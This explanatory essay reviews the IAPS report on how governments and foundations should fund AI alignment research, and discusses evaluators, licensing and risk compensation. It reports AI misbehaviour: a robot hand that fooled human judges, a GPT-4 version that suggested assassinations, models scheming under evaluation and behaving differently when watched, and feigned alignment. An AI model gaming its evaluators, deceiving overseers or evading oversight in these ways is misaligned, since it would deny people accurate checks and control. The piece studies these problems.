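# "Safeguarding the Safeguards": the IAPS report on public support for AI alignment research

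## What does the report say governments should fund, and why?

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. In December 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a report on how governments, international organisations and foundations should support this research. Oliver Guest, a research analyst at IAPS, wrote the report with Michael Aird, an IAPS affiliate, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the AI:FAR research programme at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

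Concern about AI was high that year. Hundreds of scientists and other public figures had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, China, the EU, the UK and the US were among those that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Governments were starting to ask what they could fund to reduce the risks.

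*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that public money should go first to alignment research that reduces large-scale risks, because companies already have good reason to pay for research that makes AI more useful. Most of the report covers four ways that support for alignment could backfire. Such support could speed up AI development, create false confidence, tempt companies to release systems too early, or serve a developer with bad aims.

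### Alignment, accidents and misuse

"Safeguarding the Safeguards" defines alignment narrowly, as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Some researchers reserve the word for systems that do what is morally right, and others for systems that avoid particular hazards, such as deception or a drive to gain power. Under the report's definition, a system that does what a malicious developer intended is well aligned. The report uses the developer's intentions rather than the user's because leading companies build their products that way. A chatbot company, for example, generally wants to please its customers but limits what the chatbot will do for them.

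"Safeguarding the Safeguards" uses "alignment effort" to cover three overlapping kinds of activity. The first is work that directly makes systems more aligned, such as inventing a better training method. The second is technical work that helps people catch a misaligned system before anyone builds or releases it. This includes mechanistic interpretability (examining a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to work out what algorithms it has learned), safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or inclinations) and "model organisms of misalignment", which are models that researchers deliberately build to show a failure such as deception so they can study it, much as biologists study mice. The third is funding or institutional backing for either kind of work.

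The report advises "public-interest institutions", its term for bodies that try to act in the public interest. It considers two classes of large-scale risk. An accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, for instance by pursuing a goal that no person would want and deceiving people along the way. A misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, for instance by asking a chatbot for help with a bioweapon. Better alignment can reduce both, since developers presumably don't want their systems to deceive people or help make bioweapons.

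Better alignment also makes a model a better product, and the same technique can often be used for both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Rewarding good summaries makes the model better at summarising, so customers will pay more for it, while rewarding refusals of harmful requests makes it harder to misuse.

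OpenAI's GPT-4 shows that RLHF can make a model more useful without making it safer. OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible to users, and only later ran another round to make it less harmful. An outside tester, Nathan Labenz, tried the model between the two rounds. When he posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow down progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, but the first round had made the model more useful while increasing the risk of misuse. A funder who had paid for that round as alignment research would have gotten very little safety for the money.

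### The case for putting risk reduction first

Guest and colleagues want public-interest institutions to favour projects that reduce large-scale risk the most relative to how much usefulness they add. Their examples include research on AI systems that do not seek more power than they need, methods for noticing when a system behaves in a novel way, and model organisms. They also list honesty research, but note that some of it would be commercially valuable because customers want accurate answers to everyday questions. Some of the experts who reviewed the report disagreed with the examples.

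The main argument for the rule is that companies neglect this kind of research. A neglected field has more easy discoveries left to make, so extra funding achieves more. The funding is also less likely to pay for work a company would have done anyway.

Competition is one reason companies would neglect this research. A company in a close race has reason to spend its resources on getting ahead, even if it and its rivals would all prefer that everyone spent more on safety. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) assessed seven leading companies and found that the industry was struggling to keep up with its own advances. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of an international conference of AI scientists, called for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven progress. Both are consistent with this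 explanation, but neither isolates competition as the cause.

Risk is also harder to measure than usefulness. A company learns quickly from its users and from standard tests whether a new model is more helpful. Whether the model is less likely to cause a catastrophe depends on rare circumstances and on interactions with the outside world that developers can hardly reproduce before release. Some tests exist, including MACHIAVELLI, which measures how often AI agents seek power or act unethically in simulated settings. But in a 2025 list of safety research it would like to see more of, Anthropic acknowledged that its own measurements of alignment mostly captured fairly superficial properties.

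The remaining reason is externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. A company may keep much of the value its AI systems create, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so the company has too little financial reason to reduce the risk. Guest and colleagues present this as a possibility and say they have not tried to work out how much of the benefit or the risk companies bear.

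Economists would probably add that safety research is often a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Suppose a company publishes a method for detecting deception in language models. Every rival can use it for free, so the company pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. It will therefore do less of this research than society would want, and each company may wait for another to go first. "Safeguarding the Safeguards" never uses the term "public good" and relies on externalities and neglect instead. The two arguments differ when a company keeps a method secret, because rivals cannot free-ride on it but the public still bears the risk from that company's systems.

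### Putting numbers on neglect

An invented example shows how much neglect can matter. Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects, both at the same price. Project A would reduce risk by 4 units, but there is an 80% chance that companies will do it anyway. Project B would reduce risk by only 3 units, with a 10% chance that companies will do it. The foundation's money makes a difference only if the companies would not have acted, so the expected gains are:

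- Project A: 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8 units
- Project B: 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 units

Project B is smaller, but it is more than three times as good a use of the foundation's money. The foundation does not need very precise probabilities to choose between them, because Project A would be the better choice only if the chance of companies doing it were below about a third.

This calculation does not use the ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. That ratio is mostly a stand-in for the chance that companies will do the work unprompted, which funders cannot observe, and it can mislead. For example, a minor project that reduces risk by 0.1 units and adds 0.01 units of usefulness has a ratio of 10, while a major project that reduces risk by 5 units and adds 2 units of usefulness has a ratio of 2.5. Even if companies were 70% likely to do the major project themselves, funding it would reduce risk by an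 expected 1.5 units, fifteen times the most the minor project could achieve. A project with no commercial use has an infinite ratio, however little it reduces risk.

So ranking proposals by ratio alone would lead to bad decisions, and the authors do not recommend it. They give priority to projects with the best ratios but leave room for research that makes AI much more useful, which they expect to be good for society in many cases. A funder with a large budget will run out of projects with the best ratios and should then fund those with middling ones. The ratio is justified partly because usefulness is a sign that companies will pay for the research, and partly because more useful systems can add to risk, for example by earning money for the development of more powerful ones. Still, a funder has to estimate the size of a project's effect separately.

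### What companies actually research

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up only 2% of all AI research. This figure does not show whether companies in particular neglect risk-reducing research, or which topics they avoid.

In a September 2024 IAPS paper, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams counted papers on "safe AI development" by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That term is somewhat broader than alignment and covers any technical research on developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale accident or misuse risks. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They included papers from January 2022 to July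 2024 and assigned each one to the single category that fitted best, using a language model as a check.

The first release of the study covered 61 papers. After correcting a coding error, the authors arrived at 80.

| Research area | Papers, first count | Papers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 8 | 10 |
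| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current AI methods) | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0 |
| Control (limiting harm from misaligned systems) | 0 | 0 |

In the corrected count, human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, model organisms for 1%, and multi-agent safety for none. The correction changed the shares but not the authors' conclusions about which areas have little research.

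Companies do not publish everything, so the authors also considered how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback helps with all three because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more pleasant to use. The incentives for interpretability research are more mixed. Few customers notice it, but it attracts technical talent and could help companies comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. The amount of published interpretability research may also reflect one company's preferences, since Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first count.

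From this analysis the authors predicted that three thinly researched areas would stay thin:

- **Model organisms.** A company that builds a deceptive model on purpose may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It may also increase its legal exposure, because courts could be readier to find negligence if the company knew how its products might fail. And since the models tend to be simple, the findings do little for its products.
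- **Multi-agent safety.** When several companies' systems interact and something goes wrong, it is hard to say who is to blame, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it. On the other hand, companies that sell AI agents will want those agents to cooperate well.
- **Safety by design.** This covers long-term attempts to replace today's methods with something fundamentally safer, such as systems that come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. It is unlikely to improve products soon.

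They expected more company research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

Human feedback has the most papers of any category in the study, but parts of it could still be neglected. It ranges from RLHF, which companies can use at once, to speculative ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, and the authors expect companies to concentrate on work they can use soon. Companies also have plenty of reasons to develop safety evaluations, but they have a motive to make them easy to pass. The authors conclude that governments and philanthropists might well fund evaluations however much companies spend on them. That seems right, and a rule of funding only neglected areas would wrongly exclude evaluations.

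### How solid is the count?

The study drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, in comments on Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the search had missed about half of the company's interpretability output in the period. He listed three missing papers, plus two more that would count on a broad reading. He also thought the human feedback category was far too wide, because it covered almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its initial training. Delaney replied that neither search had found the missing papers, and declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently. Conmy also pointed out two apparent misclassifications, but they came from a preliminary file that had since been corrected by hand.

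These errors should matter little to funders, because adding all five papers would only raise interpretability from 24% to about 28% of the total, and interpretability was not one of the predicted gaps. The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is more doubtful. Delaney and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has a multi-agent research team and has published relevant work, which their search missed because of the papers' titles or their first authors' affiliations.

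Stein-Perlman raised a more basic objection, that counting papers is a crude way to measure research because it ignores quality and misses valuable work that never becomes a paper. Ryan Greenblatt, the lead author of an influential paper on control, agreed, and guessed that researchers outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety in total. Another commenter asked why control was not on the list of predicted gaps, given that it had no papers and offered companies little. According to the study, control doesn't conflict with companies' interests, so they might take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. This is plausible, but it shows how much the predictions depend on judgement.

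The authors also warn against using their findings alone to choose what to fund, because they did not assess how promising each area is. A topic that companies ignore may be a dead end, or someone else may already be funding it, as the UK government was with one branch of safety by design. In a follow-up article, *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest nevertheless argued that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps.

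### A different gap

In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found the gap in a different area. They started from 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, including 383 from companies. Unlike the IAPS study, theirs included research on AI systems already in use.

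They found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and pre-release testing, and pay little attention to what happens after release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted six company papers on behavioural risks such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none from companies or universities on addiction or on users forming relationships with AI systems. The study relied on keywords, so it will have missed some papers that used other terms.

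The two studies differ mostly because they address different questions. IAPS focused on catastrophes, whereas many of the harms that concern Strauss and colleagues are smaller and already happening. A funder who strictly followed the IAPS rule could therefore neglect the research gap that Strauss and colleagues identified. Universities did not do much better, with 6% of their papers on the same topics. One reason is that companies hold the records of how people use their systems and have legal and commercial motives not to share them. Grants alone would not solve that, and Strauss and colleagues call for researchers to get access to the data.

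They also think companies focus on alignment partly for commercial reasons and partly because many people in the field worry about existential risk. If so, that worry may make up for some of the missing incentives, and research on catastrophic risks may be less neglected than Guest and colleagues' economic argument implies. Delaney and colleagues considered this but left companies' values out of their analysis, because they could not see how such values would favour one research area over another and thought companies might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rose.

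### Have companies moved into the gaps since?

At least one leading company has started to fund research on multi-agent safety. By June 2026, Google DeepMind had joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others in a $10 million call for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together, according to Tokenfeed's *Someone should study what happens when AIs talk to each other*. This counts partly against the IAPS prediction, but the money is for outside researchers, and a lot of work remains. In describing the research it wants, Schmidt Sciences says that the field still lacks realistic and reproducible environments for testing agents, and that existing studies rely on stylised games and simulated social settings.

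The prediction about model organisms was always the least certain of the three, because Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the company might continue with it whatever the incentives. The prediction about safety by design seems more reliable, since a company pursuing that research would have to move away from the methods behind its current products. But the count stops in July 2024, which is a long time ago in this field, so a funder who wants to rely on either prediction should repeat the count first.

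## Could funded research speed up AI, or make it look safer than it is?

A funder who has found a neglected way to reduce risk still has to consider how the research could backfire. Of the four ways this could happen, Guest and colleagues worry most that the research could speed up the development of more powerful AI, and next that it could make AI look safer than it is, though they did not try to rank the four carefully.

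### The relative progress problem

The IAPS report calls a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well across a wider set. More capable systems are more likely to have dangerous abilities, so society would ideally improve its safeguards faster than developers add those abilities. Safeguards include alignment, licences for developers and better cybersecurity. The relative progress problem occurs when an alignment project advances capabilities more than safeguards.

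We can think of both effects in months. Suppose a project advances safety research by three months and brings dangerous capabilities one month closer. Society would then be two months better prepared when those capabilities arrived. If the numbers were reversed, it would be two months worse prepared, even if the safety research was excellent.

Guest and colleagues describe four mechanisms that could cause this. The first is better products. Techniques that reduce risk often make a system more useful too, and useful systems earn money for the next round of training and draw in competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products. Useful systems also help researchers build their successors, although in 2023 developers used AI for this only to some extent.

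They now use it a great deal. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data to see how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. So this mechanism matters more than it did when Guest and colleagues wrote. But even without public money, companies would pay for most of the work that makes their systems useful, and a public funder who leaves that work to them probably adds little to the acceleration.

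Alignment findings can also help people design more capable models. Interpretability research studies the inner workings of models, partly to catch deception. The developers of Hyena, a model architecture for handling longer texts, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from this research. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such unintended contributions matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

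Some capabilities researchers may apply for safety funding, and they can often describe their projects as safety research without lying. Much research advances both safety and capabilities, experts can reasonably disagree about the balance, and both kinds of work need the same chips and skills. The risk of funding capabilities work is greatest in large programmes with vague definitions. Guest and colleagues were concerned about sketchy proposals for a "CERN for AI safety", though they thought a well-run version could be extremely beneficial. They recommend making applicants explain why a project reduces risk in particular, then having outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. This takes time away from research and will somewhat favour applicants who write well.

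The remaining mechanism is that warnings about AI attract people to build it. Arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe usually implies that it could be very powerful, and some listeners will conclude that they should build it first. Concern about large-scale risks was part of why the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI started their companies. Developers could make rivals feel less need to race by promising to share the benefits of powerful AI or to keep it out of military use. "Safeguarding the Safeguards" suggests that further warnings probably have little effect here too, since AI's potential already gets so much attention. That potential surely gets even more attention in 2026.

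### Can funders tell safety from capabilities?

This reasoning only works if someone can tell which kind of progress a project makes. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

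Scores on benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher "alignment" score as progress on safety.

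The study is less discouraging for funders than it sounds. Both of these benchmarks reward answers that people like, so they mostly measure usefulness, which the IAPS report tells funders not to prioritise. The correlations also show that more capable models score better, not that alignment research makes models more capable. The study does rule out using a rise in such a score as evidence that a grant reduced risk. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how new safety benchmarks correlate with capabilities, and warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now very old, and testing newer models is further complicated because they may notice that they are being tested.

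Automation could blur the distinction further. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries that projects to automate alignment research will produce a lot of capabilities progress, because an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are such similar goals. Ngo was writing about Resolution, a research organisation that had recently withdrawn a job offer to him, but he had already shared concerns about automating alignment during the interviews. His argument seems strong to the extent that the two jobs overlap. A system that can plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results for safety research could do much the same for capabilities research. Before paying for such a system, a funder would want to know who will be able to use it and for what.

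### Would it be better to wait?

One objection is that there is no hurry, because alignment research on catastrophic risks may be easier in future, when researchers will have a clearer idea of what dangerous systems look like and better AI to help them. If so, it matters less whether safety outpaces capabilities today. Guest and colleagues reply that even on this view, how the two compare will matter later. That's true, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to spend the money now or save it.

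*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI company over 18 months, starting with AI that can automate coding and ending with AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

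Each month carries some risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. These monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard in every later month. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

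Gan then moves computing power from customers to safety research until customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have got from the company's services over the 18 months. With the extra safety research concentrated early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. In both cases H falls by roughly half. Taking computing power from capabilities research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point, though this depends on how the company divides its computing power. One leading company's accounts suggest that it uses far less than 45% for paying customers, and in that case taking computing power from capabilities research would cause a smaller loss than taking it from customers.

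These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research to fit a judgement that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the effectiveness of safety research is built into the model. The main result also assumes that safety research does not advance capabilities, which leaves out the relative progress problem. When Gan allows for such side effects, fixing the division of computing power before knowing how safety research works leads to a larger loss. This gives funders a reason to pay for risky projects in stages.

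The model supports early spending because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. The exception is when safety research quickly becomes more productive as AI improves, which people who want to wait believe will happen. Gan does not estimate how quickly productivity will rise, so funders still have to judge that themselves.

### The false sense of security problem

Alignment research can also do harm by reassuring people too much. This matters most for those who decide whether to release AI systems, such as company executives and regulators, but public opinion matters too. Guest and colleagues describe three ways the research could be too reassuring.

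A system may only appear to be aligned. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. A developer may also believe that its safeguards against misuse are good enough until users find a way round them. The most worrying case is a system that deliberately behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals after release.

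In 2023, *Safeguarding the Safeguards* called discussion of such deception hypothetical because existing systems did not seem capable of it. That is now out of date. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a December 2024 evaluation in which several leading models could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave.

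Alternatively, a technique may work well on today's systems but fail on later ones. People might then conclude that AI in general is safe and see no need for new rules. The report's example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which sometimes called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile replies. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make it less blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because the episode made many more people aware of alignment problems without causing much harm.

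This argument is awkward for funders of alignment research because it seems to count against fixing visible faults. "Safeguarding the Safeguards" doesn't oppose fixing them, but it recommends that researchers say which hazards their work addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable systems. Doing so takes little effort, although researchers who depend on grants have some incentive to be optimistic about their own methods.

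The third possibility is safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. A company may do safety work mainly to improve its reputation or to avoid regulation and boycotts, which can be cheaper than reducing risk. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could commission independent experts to assess companies' claims about their alignment research and publish the results. They add that these experts should be willing to praise good work, even by a company whose general behaviour worries them, because otherwise companies have little reason to do alignment research well.

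### Sharing findings only with safety teams

Some findings could advance both safeguards and dangerous capabilities. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share these only with people who work on safeguards. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had both expressed some intention to help with this sharing.

If fewer people see a finding, fewer can check it or build on it, and the research loses much of its value as a public good. "Safeguarding the Safeguards" accepts this and says that restricted sharing will often be inappropriate. It doesn't discuss a conflict between the first two problems it raises. Secrecy may slow progress in AI capabilities, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to discover that a system is less safe than its developer believes.

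This conflict has already come up. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it was confidential and could help rivals move faster. When a committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full version, White refused, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

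The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied on December 4 that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by December 11. Sharing the material in confidence seems a reasonable compromise, since a handful of legislators are unlikely to speed up a rival's research, although a committee would need expert help to understand the evidence.

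### Letting outsiders in

Guest and colleagues also want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems, because developers have a stronger incentive to conclude that a system is ready for release. Until recently, auditors often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, partly because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

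Companies have begun to give evaluators more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. METR is allowed to tell readers when a redaction affects its findings.

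A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower and depends on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This review directly addresses the problem of a false sense of security, because it checks the tests that the company's confidence is based on.

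NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the evaluators can say so.

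All of these arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be a real check on the company, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism about authority is hard to answer without legislation. An audit by evaluators who can't insist on seeing everything could add to a false sense of security, if the public hears that a company has independent evaluators and doesn't ask what they were able to see.

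Public-interest institutions could help fund independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Evaluators with public or philanthropic funding could displease the companies they assess with less financial risk.

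### Keeping the ability to withdraw a system

Even good auditors will miss things, so Guest and colleagues want developers to be able to change or withdraw a system after releasing it. A developer can do this if it runs the model on its own computers and lets customers use it over the internet. When it discovers a problem, it can add restrictions, limit who has access or switch the model off. But if it has published the weights, other people will have copies that it cannot recall.

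Keeping a model's weights private makes some independent safety research harder, because outside researchers often need the weights to study how the model works. A developer may also hesitate to withdraw a popular system, because doing so costs it money and disrupts its customers. Withdrawal may also come too late, because a sufficiently capable model could cause serious harm while the company is still training it.

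## Could better alignment lead to harmful deployments or help people with bad aims?

Independent evaluators can help a developer find out how risky its system is. But a developer that knows the risk may still release a system that society would be better off without, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Better alignment can make such a release more likely. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem.

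### The dangerous valley

A developer might build a system that would be very profitable but could cause a catastrophe. If the system is badly aligned, even a selfish developer will hold it back, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too and the system probably wouldn't be much use anyway. If it is very well aligned, the developer will release it and society will mostly be safe. There is a range in between where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. An alignment project that moves a system into this range and no further does harm.

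Suppose someone gains B if the developer deploys the system and loses L if it causes a catastrophe, which has probability p. Their expected gain is B − pL, so they benefit only if p is below B/L. There is a valley whenever this threshold is higher for the developer than for society.

In an invented example, the developer would gain $10 billion from deployment and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, so its threshold is 10%. Society, including the developer, would gain $50 billion and lose $5,000 billion, so its threshold is 1%.

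| Probability of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Society's expected gain from deployment | Does the developer deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 billion | −$950 billion | No |
| 5% | +$5 billion | −$200 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | +$9.5 billion | +$25 billion | Yes |

When the risk is 20%, the developer keeps the system in the lab, so nobody gains or loses anything. If alignment research cuts the risk to 5%, the developer releases the system, and society faces an expected loss of $200 billion. If researchers get the risk down to 0.5%, society can expect to gain $25 billion. Society's expected loss is greatest, at almost $450 billion, when the risk is just under 10% and the developer barely profits from releasing the system.

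Research that also makes the system more useful can widen the valley. Suppose it adds $10 billion to the developer's gain, and so to society's as well. The developer's threshold doubles to 20%, while society's rises only to 1.2%. This is another reason for funders to prefer work that mainly reduces risk.

### Would a licence or a windfall clause help?

Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to get a licence before they train or deploy risky models. In the example, a regulator using society's threshold would refuse a licence at 5% and grant one at 0.5%. A regulator with a more lenient threshold of 3% would still allow some harmful releases, but far fewer than the developer would choose. The case for letting governments decide is that they gain less from any one release than the developer does, and are supposed to represent the public.

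They also suggest a windfall clause, under which AI developers would share out profits above a very high level. If such a clause took 90% of the developer's gain in the example, the developer would keep $1 billion and its threshold would fall to 1%, the same as society's. Taking half would lower the threshold only to 5%. A gain of $10 billion might be too small to trigger a real clause.

Making developers liable for harm raises the other half of the ratio, the amount they stand to lose. To bring the threshold down to 1%, that amount would have to be $1,000 billion, which very few companies could pay. Liability can therefore narrow the valley, but probably can't close it when the possible harm is this large.

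The example assumes that the developer knows the risk, but Guest and colleagues point out that a developer could also enter the valley by mistake. Suppose the risk is actually 5% but everyone believes it is 0.5%. The developer will want to release the system, a regulator with the right threshold will grant the licence, and even a windfall clause that took 90% of the gain would not stop the release. Licensing therefore depends on measuring risk well.

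The example also leaves out competition. If holding the system back would lose the developer $5 billion in business to a rival, then releasing it is worth $15 billion compared with waiting, and the threshold rises to 15%. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Company executives may not behave like players in a game, but the result suggests that people may take risks because of their rivals, even when they don't underestimate the danger.

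When there are several developers, the one willing to accept the most risk may decide for everybody. Guest and colleagues therefore want fewer organisations to be able to release dangerous systems. Governments could control access to very large computing clusters, and developers could protect their model weights from theft. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing could concentrate power in too few hands.

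### Where licensing stands

By early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed a licensing law, but it had serious proposals to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act** would create a full licensing system, with approval required before a company could release an advanced model.
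- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft and the only one with support from both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which a developer could release several generations of models.

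In the meantime, the government has some less formal control. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that a June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing before release, but that the Commerce Department that month required export licences for two of Anthropic's models after researchers found ways round their safeguards.

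The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws can help outsiders learn about a risk, but they do much less than licensing would to change how much risk a developer may accept.

### When people respond to safety by taking more risk

The valley is a case of what economists call risk compensation. Someone with better brakes may drive faster, which offsets some of the added safety. The change in behaviour can more than cancel out the improvement.

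*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft working paper, modelled this in a race between two states to use a new technology first. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can use either the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The most capable version gives it the best chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both sides.

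Making a given version of a technology safer reduces the risk directly, but it can also tempt a state to use a more dangerous version than it otherwise would. In the model, the second effect is sometimes larger, so total risk goes up. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce total risk.

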